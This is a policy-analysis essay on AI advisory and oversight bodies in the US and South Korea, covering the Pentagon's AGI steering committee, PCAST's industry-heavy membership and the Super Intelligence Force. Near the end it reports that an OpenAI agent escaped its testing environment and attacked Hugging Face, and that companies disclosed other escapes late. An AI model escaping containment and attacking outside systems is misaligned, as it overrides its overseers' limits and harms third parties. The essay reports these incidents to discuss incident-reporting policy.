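In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting their report to legislators and officials, while Congress was busy with a large budget bill. Kuiken said the commission had more or less left the executive branch to work out the contracts. The commission's mandate was trade and security, and no powerful legislator seems to have been waiting for a plan to build AGI.

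On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into a platform for training AI models and automating research. Like the commission a year earlier, the order invokes the Manhattan Project, which it compares to the new effort in urgency and ambition. However, its stated purpose is faster scientific discovery, and it doesn't make AGI a goal or cite the commission. The shared comparison is weak evidence that the commission influenced the order, because the Energy Department's laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project and its officials could easily have made the comparison on their own.

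The administration's defence budget request for 2027 came closer to the commission's proposal in scale. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is somewhat more than the original Manhattan Project cost after adjusting for inflation. But the Pentagon could use this infrastructure to run existing kinds of AI, so the request isn't a decision to build AGI.

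### The Pentagon's steering committee

In the defence authorization act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, Congress gave the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its co-chairs are the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer.

The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), also gives seats to:

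- the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau
- the undersecretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence
- the comptroller, who manages the budget
- the chief digital and AI officer

The secretary can add people from elsewhere in the department and from "innovation centers". Congress defined the innovation ecosystem to include companies and universities, so the committee might include an outsider. That could make it subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) and its rules on open meetings.

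Congress asked the committee for a policy on evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that "approach or achieve" AGI. Read literally, this excludes a system as soon as it exists. The law doesn't define AGI, so the committee can choose how much of its work concerns systems that the Pentagon might buy next year and how much concerns something more distant. According to Lawfare, an earlier version of the bill described AGI as AI with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) uses a definition from IBM, which requires a match across *any* task. Somebody could argue that the models of 2026 already meet the first definition, but it would be hard to argue that they meet the second.

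The members must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to computer chips modelled on the brain. They must also assess how AI would affect commanders, whether people could override it, and what money, staff and infrastructure the department would need. Their strategy must include guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical".

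They must also prepare defences against the use of AGI and assess whether adversaries are pursuing it. Helberg had asserted an answer to that question a year earlier, but the committee is better placed to find out, because the undersecretary for intelligence is a member and its report can have a classified annex. The deputy secretary must send the report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

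It is unclear how much work the committee has done. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found no public evidence by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up on time or that it had met. The law doesn't require the department to announce either, so both could have happened without public notice. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it might meet three or four times before the report is due, and that its busy members might leave the work to subordinates with less authority.

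At least one senator, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, has tried to keep the Pentagon interested. In March 2026 he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he wanted the committee to identify China's most influential people in AI, study the country's security practices and investigate what sabotage of frontier models might look like.

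The Pentagon has since become less open about a related part of its AI work. On Trump's orders, it renamed the chief digital and AI officer's organisation the Super Intelligence Office. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026), experts urged the Pentagon to give the public the kind of information it used to provide.

### Urging a goal and controlling a budget

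The China commission has to persuade Congress before anything happens, but the steering committee's members can do a fair amount with the powers of their own jobs. If they agree that soldiers must be able to override any AI system used in a command post, the acquisition undersecretary can put that into contracts, the service vice chiefs can change training, and the comptroller can set aside money in the next budget request. Committee member Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research, also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, so he can argue for the same rule there.

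The drawback is that these officials work for Hegseth, who had already taken a position. In a January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. His deputy could hardly publish a report concluding the opposite without his consent. The vice chiefs also have budgets to defend, and each may be reluctant to give up ships or aircraft to pay for AGI preparations. The China commissioners had no such constraints, which made it easier for them to make a bold proposal, but also to make it without working out the details.

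### Committing money and policy for ten years

Neither body can guarantee that the government will still follow its advice in 2036. One Congress can't stop a later one from repealing its laws, and a president can revoke a predecessor's orders. Governments have several ways to make a commitment last, some harder to undo than others.

| Commitment | How long it normally lasts | How a later government can end it |
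|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation for defence research | The Pentagon has two years to commit the money | Leave the programme out of the next spending bill |
| One-time money from a budget reconciliation law | Often several years | Pass a law taking back whatever agencies haven't committed |
| Multiyear contract | Usually up to five years | Cancel it and pay the contractor's cancellation costs |
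| Executive order, such as the Genesis Mission | Until a president revokes it | Sign another order |
| Pentagon directive | Until the department replaces it | Issue a new one |
| Statute | Until its end date or repeal | Pass another statute |

The multiyear contracts the China commission wanted would have made an AGI programme more expensive to stop, but even two consecutive contracts would need new money from Congress nearly every year. Kuiken cited Apollo as well as the Manhattan Project, and Apollo is the better guide to a long programme in peacetime. Congress funded it year by year under three presidents, but NASA's budget was falling before anyone reached the Moon, and in 1970 NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. Apollo also had a goal that anyone could check. An AGI programme with an ambiguous goal would be easier to cut, because opponents could claim that it had already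 succeeded or never would.

The administration wanted to fund the $46 billion in AI infrastructure through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority, as part of a $350 billion defence package. The Pentagon argued that this gave it more flexibility for large one-time investments. Appropriators in both chambers preferred yearly funding for many of the package's other items. The Senate Appropriations Committee wrote in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on priorities such as drones and munitions would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". The same is probably true of AI, because a data centre funded in 2027 will need money for electricity and staff every year, and for new chips at least once by 2036.

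The committee's policies could outlast a president more easily than a large programme could, because they cost less. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, has survived several changes of president. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need. Congress has made changes and waivers harder to hide by requiring a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, annual reports through 2029 and, since the 2026 act, written notice of each waiver.

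Congress could protect the steering committee's policy on AGI in the same way, but only in a later defence act. The committee is due to expire on 31 December 2027, about a year before the next president takes office.

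## Presidential councils in the United States and South Korea

The steering committee's members already run parts of the Pentagon, whereas the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) brings in outsiders, whom a US president can appoint and dismiss at will. In March 2026 Trump gave most of the first seats on his council to current and former leaders of technology companies, and critics objected that they would be advising on their own industry. South Korea ties its AI panel more closely to the president by making him the chair.

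### A council that each president rebuilds

RTTNews' *David Sacks And Michael Kratsios Named Co-chairs Of PCAST* (2026) traces the council to a Science Advisory Board that Franklin Roosevelt created in 1933. The history since then is not quite as continuous as the article implies when it says every later president set up something similar. Truman created a new science advisory committee in 1951, and Eisenhower moved it into the White House after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Nixon abolished it in 1973, after some of its members publicly opposed projects he favoured, such as a supersonic airliner. George H. W. Bush established PCAST in 1990. Later presidents have each had their own version, though Trump didn't appoint one in his first term until October 2019.

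Donald Trump recreated the council sooner in his second term than in his first, signing Executive Order 14177 on 23 January 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), requires the council to advise him on science, technology, education and innovation policy, answer questions from him and its co-chairs, and collect ideas from universities, companies, national laboratories, local governments and others. The council can ask agencies for information, and its members can get security clearances to advise on secret matters.

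The order also gives PCAST two jobs that come from Congress. The council serves as the advisory committee for federal research on computing and networks, which includes a good deal of AI research, and as the advisory panel for nanotechnology. PCAST therefore has a statutory reason to look at computing research even if the president has no interest in it.

PCAST can't spend money, regulate or instruct agencies. The Energy Department covers its costs from existing appropriations, and its members are paid only travel expenses. Trump's order states that it doesn't impair any agency's legal authority or the budget director's role in preparing budgets and legislation. If PCAST advised NSF to move $100 million from physics to AI, either NSF's director or the budget office could decline. The order passes most of Trump's duties under FACA to the energy secretary, but Trump must still tell Congress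 how he will respond to the council's public recommendations.

The council was originally due to close in January 2027. The Federal Register (2025) lists a September 2025 order that continued it, and such orders usually last two years.

### The first 13 members

For 14 months PCAST had co-chairs but no outside members. During that time the administration published its national AI plan and launched the Genesis Mission, making some of its biggest decisions about AI research without PCAST's help. Trump announced the first 13 appointments on 25 March 2026. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* compared the appointees with the members of the two previous councils, excluding chairs.

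| Council | Members | Academic researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, first term | 13 | 7 | 6, all from industry |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 9, from industry and government |
| Trump, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 12, all from industry or investment |

Other counts differ slightly because members joined and left and some counts include the co-chairs. The only academic is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work that underlies quantum computing.

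Seven of the other 12 are closely tied to companies that build AI models or sell the equipment for them. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, Sergey Brin co-founded Google, Jensen Huang and Lisa Su run the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, Michael Dell sells servers, and Larry Ellison is executive chairman of Oracle, which rents out data centres. Safra Catz, who also sat on NSCAI, is a former chief executive of Oracle. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run companies developing nuclear reactors and fusion power. The remaining three are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, David Friedberg, who used to run an agricultural technology company, and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange and now runs a neurotechnology start-up.

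OpenAI and Anthropic have nobody on Trump's tech advisory council. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, pointed out that Trump had passed over Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Two of the companies with the most direct knowledge of frontier models therefore had no say in the council's advice, though they also could not use the council for their own benefit.

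Biden's council included people from some of the same companies, but they held different jobs. The minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) list William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist; Phil Venables, who ran security at Google Cloud; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had chaired the first AAAI panel. Su was a member too. Councils since the Clinton administration have usually drawn their industry members from heads of research and chief technology officers, according to *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026). Only two members of Trump's first council were chief executives.

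As Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally was also paid by the company and may have owned a lot of its stock, so he had a conflict of interest much like Huang's. But he could tell the council what chips were likely to do in five years without also being responsible for Nvidia's sales. Unlike Dally, Huang can commit Nvidia to a policy during a meeting. That would be more useful if the White House mostly wants promises from companies than if it wants to know whether the companies are right.

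PCAST's range of expertise has also narrowed. The Biden White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* described members with expertise from astrophysics and agriculture to immunology and social science, 20 of them elected to the National Academies. The American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* noted an emphasis on AI and quantum technology in the new group. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, complained online that it included no biologists. His complaint became more relevant in October, when the White House decided to ask PCAST for a report on AI risks, including biosecurity.

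Trump can still add members. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that there was room for 11 more, but the correct number was probably nine, because the executive order counts the two co-chairs toward the maximum of 24. In May Trump gave one of those seats to Pam Bondi, his former attorney general. Guldogan (2026), in *Trump appoints former Attorney General Bondi to White House AI panel*, cites an Axios report that she would help federal officials coordinate with the technology leaders. If university scientists filled the other eight seats, academics would hold nine of the 24, still a smaller share than on Trump's first council.

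### Executives advising on their own industry

Several PCAST members would profit from almost any advice to build AI faster. If the council recommended more data centres, Oracle could rent them out, Nvidia and AMD could sell the chips, Dell could sell the servers, and DeWitte's company, Oklo, might sell the electricity. R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026) listed these interests member by member. DeWitte and his family held about 21.5 million Oklo shares, worth roughly $980 million at the time. Martinis also had a financial stake in his field, since he had co-founded a quantum computing start-up.

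The members disagree on some questions. Nvidia benefits from looser export controls on chips, while a company that competes with Chinese AI developers might prefer stricter ones. Andreessen's firm has fought state regulation of AI on behalf of start-ups, while large companies can absorb the cost of such rules more easily. Members might limit one another's influence here. But it is hard to name a member whose own interests would lead them to argue that the government should slow AI development, tax it, or make developers liable for more of the harm it causes.

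University scientists have interests too, since many depend on federal grants and would probably recommend more of them. That is a reason to have both groups on the council, because neither could then present its own wishes as the view of science. The near absence of academics also matters because PCAST advises on all science policy, not just AI. A month before the appointments, members of Congress including Valerie Foushee (2026) wrote to the co-chairs, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, asking them to support sustained research funding and to be more open about PCAST. Twelve of the 13 people Trump then chose don't work in a university laboratory that the cuts would affect.

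The administration has given two reasons for its approach. When it relaunched the council, the White House blamed "ideological agendas" for damaging research and promised to remove barriers to progress (*President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*, 2025). When Sacks announced the members, he called them some of the world's most accomplished leaders and said he wanted their advice to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The second reason is stronger, because companies now do most frontier AI research, and the people who run them know things about costs, power supplies and customers that few professors do.

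This doesn't explain why there is only one academic. The stated aim of the same executive order was to unite "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government," and it required members with diverse perspectives. Huang and Zuckerberg can already get a meeting with the president without a seat on PCAST. An expert on infectious disease or machine learning at a state university usually can't, so giving one a seat would add more to what the White House hears.

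Evans wasn't surprised by the list. He thinks the council's membership usually reflects the president's priorities, which in this case were AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Laura Greene, a physicist who served under Biden, called two of the members, Martinis and Su, outstanding in both science and technology.

PCAST's lack of professors may affect its choice of subjects more than the content of its reports. Subcommittees do most of the work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare the reports. Both groups can consult any scientist they like, but the council's members decide which questions to ask and which conclusions to approve.

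### Disclosure and recusal

PCAST members have normally served as special government employees, so they have had to disclose their finances. A criminal law bars them from taking part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would predictably affect their own finances or their employer's.

How much this rules out depends on the subject. A recommendation to spend more on science affects so many people that it isn't a particular matter, so any member can discuss it. A recommendation on export licences for AI chips probably is one, because it would affect a small, identifiable group of companies. Huang would then have to consider two separate interests:

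- **His job.** A federal regulation lets members of advisory committees discuss general rules despite their outside employment, as long as the rule wouldn't affect their employer differently from similar companies. Huang could probably rely on this if the rule treated all the big chipmakers alike.
- **His shares.** The regulation expressly excludes stock in the member's employer. There is an exemption for small holdings, but Huang's are worth many billions of dollars. He would have to sell them, leave the discussion or get a waiver.

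The official who appoints a committee member can grant that waiver by certifying that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is easy to meet when the president wants someone's advice because he runs Nvidia. For ordinary federal employees, the test is instead whether the financial interest is too small to affect their work. The White House applied that standard in 2025 when it gave Sacks, a venture capitalist, waivers to work on cryptocurrency and AI policy while keeping some of his investments.

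Outsiders find it hard to check whether members follow these rules. Unpaid committee members generally file confidential disclosures, as Eric Schmidt did at NSCAI. Anyone can ask the government for a copy of a waiver, but they have to know or guess that it exists. If the White House classified some members as representatives of an industry, the disclosure and recusal rules wouldn't apply to them. The order's wording doesn't make clear whether any members are classified this way, since it calls for both "distinguished individuals" and "representatives from sectors outside of the Federal Government".

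### What the councils have done about AI

Biden's PCAST published a report on AI in scientific research, *Supercharging Research*, in April 2024. Greene and the mathematician Terence Tao led the working group behind it. They were optimistic about what AI could do for the design of new materials, drugs and computer chips, but worried that only large companies had the computers and data to make the most of it. The council asked the government to:

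- expand shared computing for researchers, including the NAIRR
- give scientists secure access to more federal data
- fund basic and applied AI research that joins universities, companies and government laboratories
- build responsible use of AI into every stage of research
- try out new ways to use AI assistants in scientific work

The council had less than nine months left to push for these ideas. Congress hadn't passed a bill to make the NAIRR permanent when Biden left office and his PCAST dissolved. Some of the council's ideas continued under Trump, whose 2025 plan for AI supported the NAIRR and called for better scientific datasets. The Genesis Mission has similar aims. But NSCAI, several universities and the Energy Department's own laboratories had been making similar proposals for years, so it would be hard to find a grant that exists only because of *Supercharging Research*.

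The present council has left much less of a public record. The March announcement promised details of a first meeting, but by early November 2026 the council didn't appear to have published any report, on AI or otherwise. Full council meetings should be easy to notice because they are announced publicly. The Department of Energy's *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024), for example, announced a two-hour online meeting in May 2024 and explained that FACA required the notice. Subcommittees can do a lot of work without a public meeting, so a lack of such meetings wouldn't prove that the members had been idle.

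Its clearest AI assignment so far is the risk report. The Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission the report at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The White House confirmed in November that Trump had commissioned it, in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The people who will approve a report on the dangers of AI therefore include the heads of several companies that would have to pay for any precautions. Readers will have good reason to believe them if they find serious risks, because that finding would go against their interests, but a conclusion that the risks are small will do little to reassure people who were already worried.

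### Two AI panels that stopped work

The current president wanted PCAST, but two other federal panels on AI lost their role soon after the change of administration. Both had prominent members and official tasks in 2024.

The National AI Advisory Committee should have been the harder one to stop, because Congress required the commerce secretary to set it up and exempted it from FACA's usual two-year limit. The requirement was in the same 2021 law that created the NAIRR task force. The committee's members came from universities, companies and nonprofits. Their duties under the law included advising the president on the state of AI science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence". Congress gave the Pentagon a committee on AGI almost five years later.

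The committee first met in May 2022 and regularly published reports, on subjects from research computing to police use of facial recognition. In January 2025 it was working on advice for the incoming Trump administration, but it seems to have been inactive since. The committee still exists in law because Congress hasn't repealed the section that created it. However, the statute relies on the executive branch to appoint its members, call its meetings and pay its staff, and sets no penalty for failing to do so.

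In 2023, Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The board had no such basis in statute. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named 22 members in April 2024. They included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Huang, Su and the heads of Google and Microsoft, along with civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

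Critics objected that the government was asking AI executives how to make AI safe, and others later made much the same objection to Trump's PCAST. Mayorkas replied that he needed people who knew the technology, though he deliberately left out social media companies. The board had more members from outside business than the March 2026 PCAST appointments did, which weakens the comparison. But a Democratic administration had also chosen to give seats to the people who sold the systems.

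In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, on what cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and governments should each do to keep these systems safe. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that was the basis for the board. The same day, the department's acting secretary dismissed all members of its advisory committees. The AI board had lasted about nine months, and the department doesn't appear to have replaced it.

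The statute behind the National AI Advisory Committee made surprisingly little difference to what happened to it, but would matter more if someone wanted to revive the two bodies. A future commerce secretary could appoint new members to the committee, while a homeland security secretary would have to create a new board.

### South Korea's committee

South Korea's National Assembly passed its main AI law, usually called the AI Basic Act, in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act provides for a national AI committee under the president, who chairs it. President Yoon Suk Yeol had already launched such a committee by decree in September 2024. Lee Jae-myung, who succeeded him in June 2025, relaunched it that September as the National AI Strategy Committee, and the Assembly later wrote the new name into the act.

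The other members are ministers, presidential aides responsible for AI and national security, and outside experts whom the president appoints. As originally passed, the act allowed up to 45 members and required more than half to be outsiders. Lee's committee started with 34 outsiders and more than a dozen officials. He made one of the outsiders, Lim Moon-yeong, vice chair. Eight subcommittees on subjects such as data, defence and research talent prepare the committee's decisions.

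The act gives the committee power to "deliberate and decide" on national AI policy, including the government's basic plan for AI, research strategy, investment, data centres, regulations that hold the industry back and international cooperation. Many Korean government committees may only advise or deliberate, but when this one adopts a research strategy, ministries are supposed to carry it out.

The committee is not a regulator and can't fine a company or order it to withdraw a model. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act's duties for businesses, with fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). A company can ignore the committee's opinion of its research without any direct consequence, but a minister who ignores a committee decision is defying the president, who can dismiss ministers.

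### Getting chips to Korean researchers

One of the committee's computing decisions led to actual hardware in under a year. In February 2025 the original committee adopted a plan to obtain 10,000 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models, by the end of the year. Korean universities and start-ups had long complained that they couldn't get enough of these chips.

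In May the National Assembly passed a supplementary budget that included about 1.46 trillion won, roughly $1 billion, to buy GPUs. In July the science ministry chose three companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, to buy and run about 13,000 of them. The government was to allocate most of these GPUs, and around the end of the year the ministry invited universities, research institutes and companies to apply for time on them. By comparison, the NAIRR pilot started almost four years after NSCAI recommended it.

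The government had more trouble with a larger project, a national AI computing centre to be built by a company that the state and private investors would own together. It offered the contract twice in the first half of 2025, and nobody bid. Companies disliked the terms, under which the state would hold 51% of the shares, investors might have to buy back the state's shares later, and the centre would have to use a rising proportion of Korean-made chips.

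Lee's new committee took up a revised plan at its first meeting in September 2025. The state would now own less than 30%, and the government had dropped the buyback and the quota for Korean chips. A group of companies led by Samsung SDS bid the following month, proposing a site in Haenam, on the south-western coast. The plan was to have 15,000 GPUs there by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. The committee could give the project political backing, but it couldn't make companies invest on terms they thought were bad.

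The argument about executives also applies to South Korea. Lee's first senior secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo, had come from Naver, and his science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had run AI research at LG. Naver was one of the companies that won part of the GPU contract. Only a few Korean companies could have run that many chips, so the result isn't evidence of favouritism. But Korea has only a handful of large technology companies, so a president who wants officials with experience of building AI models will find most of them in the companies that bid for government contracts.

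### What changes with the president in the chair

A PCAST recommendation needs support from the president, then an agency, then the budget office, and then Congress. The South Korean president chairs his country's council, so most of the people who could block a proposal inside the government are already in the meeting and can either object there or go along. Once he has agreed to a proposal in front of his ministers, they can't easily claim later that they were waiting to hear his view.

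The president's support matters more to an advisory committee in South Korea than in the United States. Under South Korea's constitution, the National Assembly can cut the government's budget, but it can't increase an item or add a new one without the government's consent, so the president's budget sets the upper limit. In the United States, Congress can spend more than the president wants, or give nothing to a programme he supports.

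The GPU purchase is weaker evidence than it appears for having a president chair the committee. By February 2025 the Assembly had impeached Yoon for declaring martial law, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, was chairing the committee as acting president. Choi also controlled the budget ministry, and his ability to write the plan into a budget may have mattered more than his role as acting president. Both main parties also wanted to spend more on AI, so the government might have funded the purchase without any committee.

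An elected president chairs South Korea's committee, which gives it input legitimacy that PCAST has only indirectly. Voters who dislike the committee's decisions know whom to blame. But his role also makes the committee less independent. Outsiders are the majority, but they owe their seats to the president and seem unlikely to outvote him in front of his cabinet. An outside expert who thinks the national plan is a waste of money has to say so to the person who announced it. Nixon's science advisers could disagree with him from a separate committee, although he then abolished it.

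A panel tied to the president is also vulnerable when he gets into political trouble. Yoon's committee was less than three months old when he was impeached, and the members he had chosen lost their places when Lee relaunched it. The committee itself survived. Twelve days after the impeachment, the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act with support from both main parties, and the act kept the president as the committee's chair, whoever held the office.

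## The Super Intelligence Force and the federal testing centre

South Korea's AI committee is established in statute, so a president would need the National Assembly's help to abolish it. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post, without an act of Congress, and he could disband it just as quickly. Its power over AI developers comes from the agencies that its members run. But the Commerce Department issued the order that forced a developer to withdraw its best models in June 2026, four months before the task force first met. The department also runs the federal centre that tests AI models.

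### The name, the accord and the charter

The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to write "SI" where they used to write "AI" in reports, websites and other documents, as far as the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines that far surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. The administration's term also covers ordinary chatbots, so the task force's name doesn't mean that its members expect superintelligent machines soon.

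The order also gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of SI. If Congress or an agency later imposes duties on "SI developers", the definition could determine whether those duties apply to a handful of companies or to thousands.

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Each company promised to:

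- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it too
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of getting problems fixed

On paper this goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't require outside auditors. But the accord created no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it didn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing. None of the four promises requires companies to publish what the auditors find, so a company could hire a lenient auditor, keep the results private and still claim to have kept its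 word. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in the accord's text, which is described in Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

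Trump announced the task force five days later, on 4 October. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started the 120 days it has to report (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its report is therefore due on 12 February 2027.

The charter allows the work to continue beyond 120 days or an agency to take it over, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. An agency with its own staff and budget would have a better chance of getting the recommendations implemented.

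### What the members can already order

The most useful thing to know about the members is what they could do tomorrow without consulting each other.

| Member | Office | Existing powers that affect AI companies or research |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | Sets priorities for the intelligence agencies, including what they try to learn about foreign AI, and shapes their budgets |
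| Andrew Ferguson (vice chair) | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | With the commission's approval, demands company records and sues over unfair or deceptive practices |
| Emil Michael (vice chair) | Pentagon undersecretary for research and engineering | Directs much of the Pentagon's research spending |
| Scott Kupor (vice chair) | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Can let agencies hire AI specialists through a faster process |
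| Pete Hegseth | Defence secretary | Decides which AI the armed forces buy and on what terms |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Imposes financial sanctions and leads reviews of foreign investment in American companies |

Vice President JD Vance and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, are also members. Neither can give orders to companies, but both have influence with Trump. Wiles is also one of the report's two recipients, along with Trump.

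Ferguson has the most direct power over developers, and he could use it to give the voluntary accord some force. If a company that signed it told customers that outsiders audit its models but never hired an auditor, the FTC could sue for deception under a 1914 law. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can obtain an order against repeating it, and breaking the order can be expensive. The case would be harder if the company had promised only "robust internal controls", because almost any controls might pass as robust.

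Clayton has much less power over companies now than he had in his last Washington job. From 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, the SEC brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in that time and obtained over $10 billion in penalties and repaid profits. He has said he expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The comparison is a little misleading, because banks have good reason to listen to Federal Reserve examiners, who can follow a friendly talk with an order, while Clayton's task force can't issue orders.

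Some of the members have also worked in the industry. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which fought California's SB 1047, and Michael was Uber's chief business officer (Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*). The incomplete lists of members in Hindustan Times' reports don't include Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. If he isn't a member, the task force lacks the official who used the government's strongest existing tool against a developer.

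### What they can do together

Under its charter, the task force recommends ways to improve the federal response to AI incidents using powers that agencies already have. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that companies would still be the main managers of AI risk. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained to CNN that the effort lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times.

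Coordination can still be valuable. If an AI model breaks into a power company's computers, the developer might reasonably call the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department or the Pentagon, and each might assume that another was handling it. Deciding in advance which agency takes the call requires no new law.

At the October meeting, the members commissioned PCAST's risk study and agreed to develop a system for AI laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). They also agreed to set up a committee, including the Justice Department and the FTC, to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection. They didn't discuss any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV.

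PCAST's study is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research that people could use for good or harm, and "model control and accountability". The last is closest to the fear that people could lose control of AI, which the AAAI panel played down in 2009. David Sacks takes part in both the task force and PCAST, so he is involved in both requesting and overseeing the study. Zuckerberg and Huang sit on PCAST and signed the accord, so they may have to judge their own promises.

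The timetable may be the bigger problem. PCAST has to finish before mid-February to inform the task force's report, and it would normally approve a report at a public meeting announced in advance. Biden's council spent about 11 months on its report about AI in science. PCAST could produce a decent summary of existing research in under four months, but it would have little time to run new experiments or check what companies told it.

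### Getting companies to report incidents

The plan for early warnings responds to escapes by AI agents. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's agents escaped from its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more such escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

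A company may delay reporting because it doesn't yet know what happened, doesn't know whom to call, or fears lawsuits and bad publicity. A voluntary system deals well with the first two reasons, since it can accept incomplete reports and name an office to receive them, but it does little about the third. The task force has tried to sound firm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it can't itself punish a company that keeps quiet. Ferguson or the Justice Department could, if the company's silence broke an existing law.

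California may make the task force's standard enforceable. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents, and it lets the state accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it violates state law. If the task force's standard were strict enough for California to accept, companies that opted for it could be fined for breaking it, even though it would be only guidance at the federal level.

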